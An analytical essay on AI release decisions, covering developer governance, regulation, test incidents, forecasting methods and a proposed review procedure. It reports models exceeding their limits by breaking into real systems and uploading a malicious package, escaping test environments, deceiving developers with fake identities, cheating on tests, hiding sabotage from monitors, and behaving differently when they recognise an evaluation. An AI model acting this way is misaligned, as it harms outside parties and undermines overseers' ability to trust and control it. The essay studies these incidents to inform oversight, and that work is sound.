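At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the report is adequate and whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the decision depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

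OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from across the company, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Google DeepMind also leaves approval to internal governance bodies. In all three companies, the people who make the final decision work for the developer, as they did at Morton Thiokol before the Challenger launch.

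Anthropic has done the most to involve outsiders. If a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for AI research, and the public version leaves out important evidence, an independent reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice. But the reviewer receives the report up to a week after the board does and has 30 days to comment. The executives have usually made their decision by then, so the review may come too late to affect it. Anthropic says it is working to have reviews finished earlier.

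### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework every year explaining how they identify, reduce and govern catastrophic risks, according to AESOP Academy (2026). When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of those risks. The law doesn't set a level of risk that would make a release illegal.

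The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the code must write a Safety and Security Model Report on each of its most capable models. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, what could make that conclusion wrong, and how the developer decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that OpenAI has committed to reconsidering its reports at least every six months.

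These reports could be very useful to an auditor because they cover both a judgment and how it affected a decision. Besides asking for documents, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to tell developers to restrict or withdraw a model, and to fine developers that refuse.

The rules are weaker on what happens before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with both sets of rules, covers externally deployed models but includes internal use only in some cases, to address the risk of models getting around human oversight. Yet several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened while companies were still testing their models. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements.

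### Tests that reached real systems

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal the behaviour.

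The models clearly entered real systems, but less is known about the process because the account comes from the company whose tests went wrong. The incidents show that a developer can cause harm at the first step of its release procedure, before it has decided whether to release the model. To find out whether a model can break into computers, testers have to let it try, so a single wrong setting can lead it to attack a real system.

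OpenAI had a similar failure in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach a week later. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents escaped from testing environments. If the state's count is right, OpenAI has had plenty of precursor events to learn from.

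### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face breach by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). The company also put its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and that it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Unlike NASA's managers before the Challenger launch, OpenAI treated the model as dangerous until shown otherwise.

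Anthropic did not pause, arguing that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with the break-ins during its own tests, which it had begun to disclose in July. But OpenAI's pause doesn't prove that it was the more careful company, since it may have had more to fix.

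OpenAI then expanded its monitoring. Under the August rules, it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detected suspicious activity. If staff couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the work. A model could keep running for about an hour after the system detected a problem, which is a long time for software but much better than a week. The rule also gave safety staff the authority to stop work, which Thiokol's engineers had lacked. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored, so a competitor that skipped it would save a lot of money.

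In September, OpenAI's new monitoring detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access, so the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In July, it had missed a breach for a week. The pause is good evidence that the new procedure changed a decision, but weaker evidence that it reduced harm, because nobody knows what the model would have done with its access. The error also happened a month after OpenAI had announced stronger barriers between its models and the internet.

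OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, extends the rules to a model's whole life. As EconoTimes describes them, a model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before public release. If a research model reaches the internet, the control system automatically pauses the work. Staff can also order a halt, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds. If the control system fails, output from the most capable research models stops.

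The review before employees use a model may matter as much as the review before public release, because employees can connect the model to the internet and to company systems. So far, the only public description of how these reviews work comes from OpenAI.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but scrapped the release after researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

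The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 hurt OpenAI commercially. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came just before the company's annual developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Investors had also been reacting badly to news about safety problems, which makes it less likely that the decision was a publicity stunt to make the technology look powerful, as sceptics suspected. A company that gives up a launch in these circumstances probably takes its test results seriously, so this is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI's procedure can stop a release.

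It is weaker evidence about whether the tests identify the right models. The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had gone through what OpenAI calls a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which a model must pass before employees can use it. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market when the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, published its own tests on the day the news about GPT-6.1 came out. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, according to Jackson. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave better in reality, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

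OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 for behaviour somewhat like that of a model it was already selling. GPT-6.1's behaviour may have been considerably worse, but outsiders can't tell without comparable results for both models.

How much harm a developer prevents by shelving a model also depends on what people use instead. Suppose GPT-6.1 would have taken a harmful unauthorised action in 3 of every 10,000 tasks, and GPT-6 does so in 2 (these figures are hypothetical, because nobody has published the real rates). If users stay with GPT-6, shelving GPT-6.1 prevents one harmful action per 10,000 tasks, not three. If they switch to a competitor's model that takes 4, shelving GPT-6.1 leads to one more harmful action per 10,000 tasks than releasing it would have.

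OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while working on the failings. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement. If its alignment is much better, the delay was useful. The ratings don't show whether it is, because they measure what a model can do and not how it tends to behave.

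Jackson mainly objects that a private company made the decision alone, despite strong financial reasons to release its best model. He thinks governments should assess models and decide whether they are safe enough. OpenAI acted against its short-term interest with GPT-6.1, so the case supports him less than it might seem to. But one good decision is weak evidence that the company will make another, and a less cautious competitor could ignore the same test results.

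### Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration

A 2026 dispute over a risk report concerned how much AI was speeding up AI research. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold crossed if it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate and AI's contribution could plausibly explain much of the increase.

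Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, effective computing power is multiplied by nine. At double the rate, it would be multiplied by 9 × 9 = 81 in a year, not 18. Making researchers twice as productive wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

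In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

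The two positions are closer than they look, because METR measured well-specified tasks while the threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole. The episode still shows that an outside evaluator with access to internal evidence can find a serious weakness in a developer's reasoning. It is less clear that METR changed Anthropic's mind, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and leaving a known risk out of a securities filing can lead to lawsuits.

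There is also no sign that the understatement caused harm, or that correcting it prevented any. Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to stop once it crosses this threshold. The company promises to delay development if it can't make a strong case for safety, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. OpenAI reported High self-improvement capability in the same month, so Anthropic would struggle to produce that evidence.

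Crossing the threshold brings more scrutiny, since heavily redacted risk reports on such models must now go to an outside reviewer. The public will still find it hard to judge who is right, because the published assessment omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up too.

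## Which methods carry over to AI release decisions, and how to test them

METR could correct Anthropic's estimate because it had inside evidence and a question narrow enough to measure. Most questions in a release decision are harder to check, so a method that worked in a forecasting tournament or an operating theatre may not work at an AI company. The settings differ in five ways that affect how well a method works or whether anyone can tell if it works.

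| | Forecasting tournament | Airline safety | Surgical checklist | AI release decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of feedback | Weeks or months | Daily for errors, years for crashes | Days or weeks | Days for incidents, perhaps decades for catastrophes |
| Clarity of outcomes | Yes or no by a set date | Clear | Clear | Clear for a break-in, often unclear for a model's part in a later harm |
| Base rates | Usually available | Decades of flights | Thousands of operations | A few recent releases |
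| Incentives of the judges | Nothing to gain from a wrong answer | A crash hurts every airline | Skipping a step saves time | Delay costs the company sales |
| Reaction to being tested | None | Aircraft don't react, though crews may | Staff may take more care | The model may recognise the test |

Release decisions are fairly similar to decisions in the other settings when the risk is a small incident. A developer soon learns whether outsiders have bypassed a model's filters or an agent has attacked a real system. There are no base rates for catastrophes, but a developer can estimate them for small incidents from its last few releases. These estimates go out of date quickly because each model can do things the previous one couldn't.

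Forecasters have worse incentives in AI release decisions than in a tournament. A volunteer who forecast Berlusconi's resignation lost nothing if Berlusconi stayed in office, but an employee who forecasts that a model will misbehave may delay a product that colleagues have spent months building.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an aircraft part, an AI model might behave better because it is being watched. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release, and its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some are weakening faster than they had expected. AISI also calls models' awareness of being tested an important limitation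 of its own results, because a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour.

A model's output doesn't always show that it has recognised a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72 percent of the time and disclosed this in 11 percent. Testers who rely on what a model writes will therefore miss most cases where it has recognised a test.

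It does no harm for a model to recognise a test if it behaves the same way regardless. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety evaluations with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was measuring changed its success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect objective moved the rate in the opposite direction.

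A small experiment on a newer model seems to conflict with this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34 percent of the time in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The rate fell to 7 percent when the researcher added a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. But the line partly reveals the test's purpose, so the result may be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's. The researcher calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days.

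Test results can therefore make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, so a developer can't correct for this by adding a fixed margin. Underestimating the danger is the worse error. Suppose a developer gives a new model a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and that safe models pass its alignment tests 90 percent of the time and dangerous ones 10 percent. A pass then lowers the chance of danger to about 3 percent. If a dangerous model recognises the tests half the time, and passes as often as a safe one when it does, a pass lowers the chance only to about 12 percent. If it always recognises them, a pass leaves the chance at 20 percent. Repeating the tests helps little, because a model that recognised the first one will probably recognise the next.

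In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The researchers also measured how well the models could tell such simulations from real use, which helps readers judge how far to trust a finding of no sabotage. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and real use, and with auditors who search for bad behaviour.

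Monitoring can miss sabotage if it checks only a model's finished work. In some of AISI's tests, models continued sabotage that was already under way earlier in a task. When Claude Mythos Preview did this, it reasoned about the sabotage while presenting its work as harmless in 65 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for two older Claude models.

### Verdicts on six methods

Scored forecasts carry over well to questions that can be settled within a few months of release, such as whether someone will publish a way around the model's biological filters within 60 days. A developer could ask its reviewers dozens of such questions about every model and would soon know which reviewers to trust. It can also ask them to forecast the chance of a catastrophe, but it will have no scores to show whether those forecasts are any good.

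Aggregation also carries over, though less well inside a single company, because employees who have read the same test results and want the same launch to succeed will make similar mistakes. If the errors of n reviewers are equally large and have a correlation of r with one another, the average has

r + (1 − r) / n

times the squared error of one reviewer. With r at 0.6, averaging any number of colleagues removes at most 40 percent of it. A developer would gain more from adding two outsiders than from adding ten more employees. It should also leave out the extremizing step for rare dangers, since this can make a serious risk seem to vanish.

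Most structured techniques are not worth adopting for AI release decisions. The exception is listing rival explanations, because a model can pass a test for at least three reasons: it is safe, the testers failed to bring out what it can do, or it recognised the test. Reviewers should start from a base rate and estimate how likely the result would be under each explanation, two steps that the scoring rule in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses omits.

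Written standards are useful mainly for making judgments easy to check later. A standard could require every risk report to give a probability, a date and the threshold that would have changed the decision. Current frameworks don't require these. Detailed rules about testing methods will quickly become outdated. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress has outpaced several risk management practices, and proposes working out best practice with developers before anyone writes formal standards. The evidence that well-written reports are more accurate is weak for intelligence analysts, so there is little reason to expect it to be true of AI risk reports.

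Outside review is more promising, although the evidence is thin. An outside reviewer loses no sales when a developer delays a launch, and METR found a weakness in Anthropic's reasoning that the company's own process had missed. But a reviewer who needs the developer's permission to see the next model has a reason to soften its criticism. Review also has to happen before the release decision, and Anthropic's rules don't yet guarantee that.

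Incident reporting has the best case of the six methods because it relies least on judgment about the future. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its own hacking tests. It paused its riskiest tests. It then tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By October it could resume most of the paused tests. AISI was correcting its own work, which is easier than persuading another organisation to correct theirs, but few forecasts have had such a clear effect on an organisation's actions.

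Small incidents are also frequent enough to measure. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models broke the rules in between 7.8 and 14.1 percent of AISI's hacking tests. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 67 of 475 runs. A developer could test whether a change had halved this rate with only about 300 runs of each version.

Some of these attempts are warning signs of worse behavior. In a test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. The attempt did no damage but set off a security alert. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases. A model that learned to hide its cheating would appear to cheat less.

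### Breaking a harm into steps

Release thresholds mostly concern capabilities, whereas quantitative risk modelling is meant to estimate the harm itself. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapt fault trees from nuclear engineering to AI. They choose a scenario, such as a criminal gang holding a company's data to ransom, and divide it into steps that must all succeed. They estimate the risk without AI, pick test scores that should predict how much AI helps, ask experts to estimate its effect on each step, and combine the results.

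The experts follow the IDEA protocol, whose initials stand for its four stages:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the evidence and makes an estimate alone.
2. **Discuss.** The experts see one another's estimates and argue about the differences.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second answer.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second answers.

For every quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the chance that the true value lies in that range. The questions are specific. An expert might have to estimate how likely a gang would be to develop a certain piece of malware if it had a model that could solve one named coding problem but nothing harder.

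Here is a short example with invented numbers.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 200 | 400 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Chance of then reaching important systems | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Chance of then avoiding detection | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the victim then pays | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Successful attacks a year | 2.4 | 14.4 |
| Damage at $5 million an attack | $12 million | $72 million |

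The damage rises sixfold even though no single probability rises by more than half. A developer that looked at each step separately might have called every change modest. The model also helps defenders choose safeguards. Halving the chance of success at any step halves the damage, so they can pick whichever step is easiest to block.

Errors multiply in the same way. The damage estimate is the product of six numbers: the attempts, four probabilities and the damage per attack. If each is 50 percent too high, the result is 1.5⁶, or about 11 times too high. If some errors are high and others low, they partly cancel. For k independent errors, each typically a factor of e, the typical error in the product is about

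e^√k

which here is 1.5^2.45, or a factor of 2.7. Whether an estimate is off by a factor of 3 or 11 therefore depends on whether the errors have a common cause.

If an AI model deliberately does badly in tests, or the testers fail to bring out its full abilities, every estimate based on its scores will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of this would outweigh every other number in the calculation, but their published method assumes that the scores are accurate.

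Another common cause is the attacker's skill. Suppose half of all gangs are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 90 percent of the time, while the rest succeed 10 percent of the time. The average chance of success at each step is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives a 0.25 chance of completing both. The real chance is 0.41, because the gangs that pass the first step are mostly skilled. Murray and colleagues address this by asking experts to estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded. The correct estimate for the second step is then 0.82, and an expert who forgets the assumption will give a figure that is far too low.

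To express uncertainty, they run the calculation many times, each time drawing every number from within one expert's stated range. This produces a spread of possible damages instead of a single figure. They admit that the spread probably understates the most extreme outcomes, which is a serious drawback for assessing catastrophic risk. They also chose their scenarios from about 560 combinations of attacker, target and method, and favoured those with a historical record, so the total would not include an entirely new kind of attack.

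As a check, they secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review. He objected to all three. The test was clever, but it involved only one person, and noticing a planted mistake is easier than knowing that the other nine numbers were right.

The European Union's code of practice tells AI developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found no agreement about what that is. The paper points out that nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, while a general-purpose AI model is used in too many settings for anyone to make such a list. Risk modelling is therefore better suited to a particular misuse, such as ransomware or a biological attack. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti,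 2025) takes this narrower approach, estimating how much a given improvement in AI's abilities would raise the chance of an outcome such as an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist.

### Forecasts of biological risk

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the extinction tournament, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that an epidemic caused by people, by accident or on purpose, would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also estimated how this chance would change if AI gained certain abilities. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median answers.

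| Situation | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3 percent |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems on a written test | 1.5 percent |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25 percent |
| The same, with stronger safeguards on models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4 percent |

Release decisions need estimates like these, which compare the danger with and without a precaution. If the experts are right, safeguards would remove nearly all the added risk. But nobody can score that judgment, and what happens in 2028 will provide very little evidence about a risk of 1 in 70 or 1 in 250.

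Most participants were wrong on the part of the study that researchers could check. They thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but when the institute and the non-profit SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

If the conditional forecasts were sound, this news should have raised estimates of the risk to about 1.5 percent. Later that year the institute asked 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, a very similar question, and their median estimate was again 0.3 percent. Most were new respondents, and better safeguards may explain part of the gap. People may also find a hypothetical ability more alarming than one that exists and has not yet led to disaster. A developer that fixes its response in advance would have to decide whether to believe the 1.5 percent estimate or the 0.3 percent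 one.

The later survey is more useful because it included questions whose answers could be checked. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models from mid-2025. The forecasters predicted how many in each group would complete all three main tasks.

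| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6 percent | 5.2 percent |
| Superforecasters' median | 8 percent | 16 percent |
| Everyone's median | 12 percent | 27 percent |
| Virologists' median | 30 percent | 40 percent |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. The forecasting groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Still, superforecasters had done worse than experts at predicting what AI could do, and here they seem to have done better at predicting what people could do with it, so a developer probably needs both superforecasters and experts.

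The trial's percentages come to about five successes in one group and four in the other, which is too few to rule out that AI nearly triples a novice's chances. The data do rule out a success rate near the 27 percent that the typical forecaster expected from novices with AI. AI has improved greatly since mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about the models developers are releasing now.

Together, the two studies also show that two tests of the same danger can support opposite conclusions. AI did well on a written virology test sooner than experts expected, but they were too quick to expect it to help beginners with lab work. In 2025, a release rule based on the written test would have required the strictest precautions, while one based on the lab trial would have required none.

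After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of an epidemic, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and the estimates converged more than estimates of the risk of extinction from AI had after months of argument.

### Language models as expert panels

A conventional expert panel takes three or four months, and a developer may release its AI model before the panel finishes. Murray and colleagues needed up to a month of part-time work from each expert for a single risk model. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested whether language models could replace the experts. They gave copies of a language model different professional backgrounds, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. Each copy made an estimate with reasons, read an anonymous summary of the others' views, and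 revised its answer.

The researchers first had the panels predict results that were already known. A panel saw the scores of other AI agents on a hacking test and had to estimate the score of one that had been left out. Panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean. Most of this skill disappeared when the researchers hid the names of the agents and the test, so the panels were clearly using knowledge about the agents. Some of that knowledge may have been memory of published results, which the researchers tested for separately.

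They then repeated a study in which people had estimated how much AI would help criminals write malware. On average, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates were 5 points away from those of one of the two human panels, and the Opus panel's were 13 points away. The two human panels differed from each other by nearly 17 points. Both AI panels were closer to that panel than the other human panel was, but this is weak evidence that they were accurate, because at least one of the human panels must have been far from the truth.

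Copies of the same AI model also agreed with each other too readily. When the copies were given different backgrounds, their answers were 2.4 points apart before discussion and only 0.5 apart afterwards. Different models given the same background started 4.8 points apart and ended 4.4 apart. A panel of five copies is therefore closer to one expert than to five, so a developer should use models from several companies. The panellists' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the test.

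In another comparison, the AI panels estimated much smaller ransom payments than human experts had. The briefing gave a 30 percent chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The panels' written reasoning showed that most of the copies had started from the product of the two, $165,000, instead of the payment itself. With a clearer question, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6 percent of the human median. Researchers can find and fix such a mistake in an afternoon, which is an advantage over a human panel. But if they look for mistakes only when the models disagree with people, they will make the two seem more alike than they are.

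The panels were least reliable on distant events and on open-ended quantities, such as how many people would attempt an attack, and catastrophe estimates depend most on those numbers. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop also had concerns about simulated experts, and nobody has settled how to check simulated experts' estimates when the truth is unobservable. A further objection for release decisions is that a developer might use its own model to judge the danger of a closely related one. AI panels are good enough to draft estimates and find unclear questions, but people should still make the estimates that a release depends on.

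### A procedure for one release

The methods that carry over can fit into a single review without adding much time to it.

1. **Set the rule.** Before testing begins, executives write down a threshold and what they will do if the estimate exceeds it. For example, if the chance that the model will attack an outside system in its first 90 days of use is above 5 percent, they will release it without internet access. They give the rule to an outside reviewer and don't tell the forecasters the threshold.
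2. **Forecast the tests.** Six to ten people, at least a third of them from outside the company, separately record what they expect the evaluations to find.
3. **Test the model.** The testers also report how often it seemed to recognise a test, and include some tasks copied from real use.
4. **Estimate, discuss, estimate again.** The forecasters see the results and separately estimate the chance of each harm, both for a full release and for the restricted one. They then discuss their reasons and privately revise their answers, and the organisers combine them.
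5. **Get an outside view.** The reviewer sees the same evidence, gives a separate probability, and reports to the board before anyone decides.
6. **Decide.** Executives can override the rule, but they must explain why in writing.
7. **Score.** After 90 days, the reviewer settles the questions and publishes the scores.

Forecasting test results takes perhaps an hour per person, and the forecasts can be scored within weeks, even if the company never releases the model. It also shows whether the tests affect anyone's opinion. If people's estimates of the danger don't change after an evaluation comes out worse than expected, the company is ignoring its tests.

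The estimates in step 4 are conditional on the release option, so only the set for the chosen option can be compared with what happens. Executives will tend to choose the full release when the forecasts are reassuring, so the scores will provide little evidence about how the more worrying models would have behaved if fully released. If an estimate falls very close to the threshold and both options seem acceptable, the company could choose between them at random. Over many releases, this would show what effect the restriction has.

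### A trial of the procedure

Nobody has tested these steps together, so a developer that adopted them would be relying on evidence from other fields. A trial would be feasible if several companies took part. Suppose five developers each release four models a year and review each model for three dangers, such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. That makes 60 reviews a year. The organisers could randomly assign 30 to the new procedure and leave the other 30 unchanged.

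Reviewers in both groups privately answer the same ten short-range questions for each review, and the organisers compare Brier scores. The usual procedure doesn't involve forecasts, so the organisers must keep these answers from the executives, or they would be changing the procedure they want to compare against. Each group would have 300 questions, but questions about the same model tend to turn out the same way. If their outcomes have a correlation of c, m questions from one review are worth only

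m / (1 + (m − 1)c)

independent ones. With c at 0.3, ten questions are worth 2.7, and 300 are worth about 81. This would be enough to detect a large improvement in accuracy but not a small one.

To test whether the procedure changes decisions, executives would record their plans before each review and their actions after it. If they change their plans after 10 percent of the usual reviews and 40 percent of the new ones, a year of the trial would probably be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a rise from 10 to 20 percent would take about 400 reviews, or nearly seven years. Because a changed decision isn't always a better one, the outside reviewers should also judge whether the evidence supported the change, without knowing which procedure the company used.

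A trial that measures precursor events needs a different design. If the hacking review leads a company to delay a model, the delay also affects the biological risk, and the two groups are no longer separate. So the organisers would have to assign whole releases at random, and would have only 20 a year. They should count incidents per million tasks as well as in total, because a restricted model may cause fewer incidents only because people use it less. They should also give more weight to incidents that came closer to serious harm.

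A successful trial could show that the procedure makes short-range forecasts more accurate and leads executives to change their minds. After several years it might also show fewer dangerous incidents, but catastrophes are far too rare for a trial to detect a reduction in them. It would also provide little evidence about developers that refused to take part, or about harm from a competitor's model that people use instead. If models got better at recognising tests during the trial, a procedure that worked in the first year might fail in the third.

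The clearest sign of commercial pressure would be a gap between employees' and outsiders' forecasts on the same questions, especially if it widened as a launch approached. If employees give a set of incidents a 5 percent chance on average, outsiders give them 12 percent, and 14 percent of them happen, the employees are consistently too optimistic. Executives who override the rule because they honestly disagree with it should sometimes be more cautious than it requires, so a record in which every override favours release suggests that commercial interests are driving the decisions.

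If forecasters found out that the threshold was 5 percent and gamed it, a suspicious number of their estimates might fall between 4 and 5 percent. A company could also improve its Brier score by choosing easy questions, so the organisers should write the questions and compare each score with what someone would get by always forecasting the base rate.

The simplest way to cheat would be to report fewer incidents. Organisers could detect this by having outsiders search for incidents independently. Suppose the company reports 40 incidents, outsiders find 20, and ten appear on both lists. The outsiders' search suggests that the company reports half of all incidents, so the total is about

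40 × 20 / 10 = 80

If the company reports only 20 incidents the next year, while outsiders again find 20 and five appear on both lists, the estimate is still 80, even though the company's reports have halved. The method assumes that every incident is equally likely to appear on a given list. In practice, conspicuous incidents will tend to appear on both, so the true total is probably higher.
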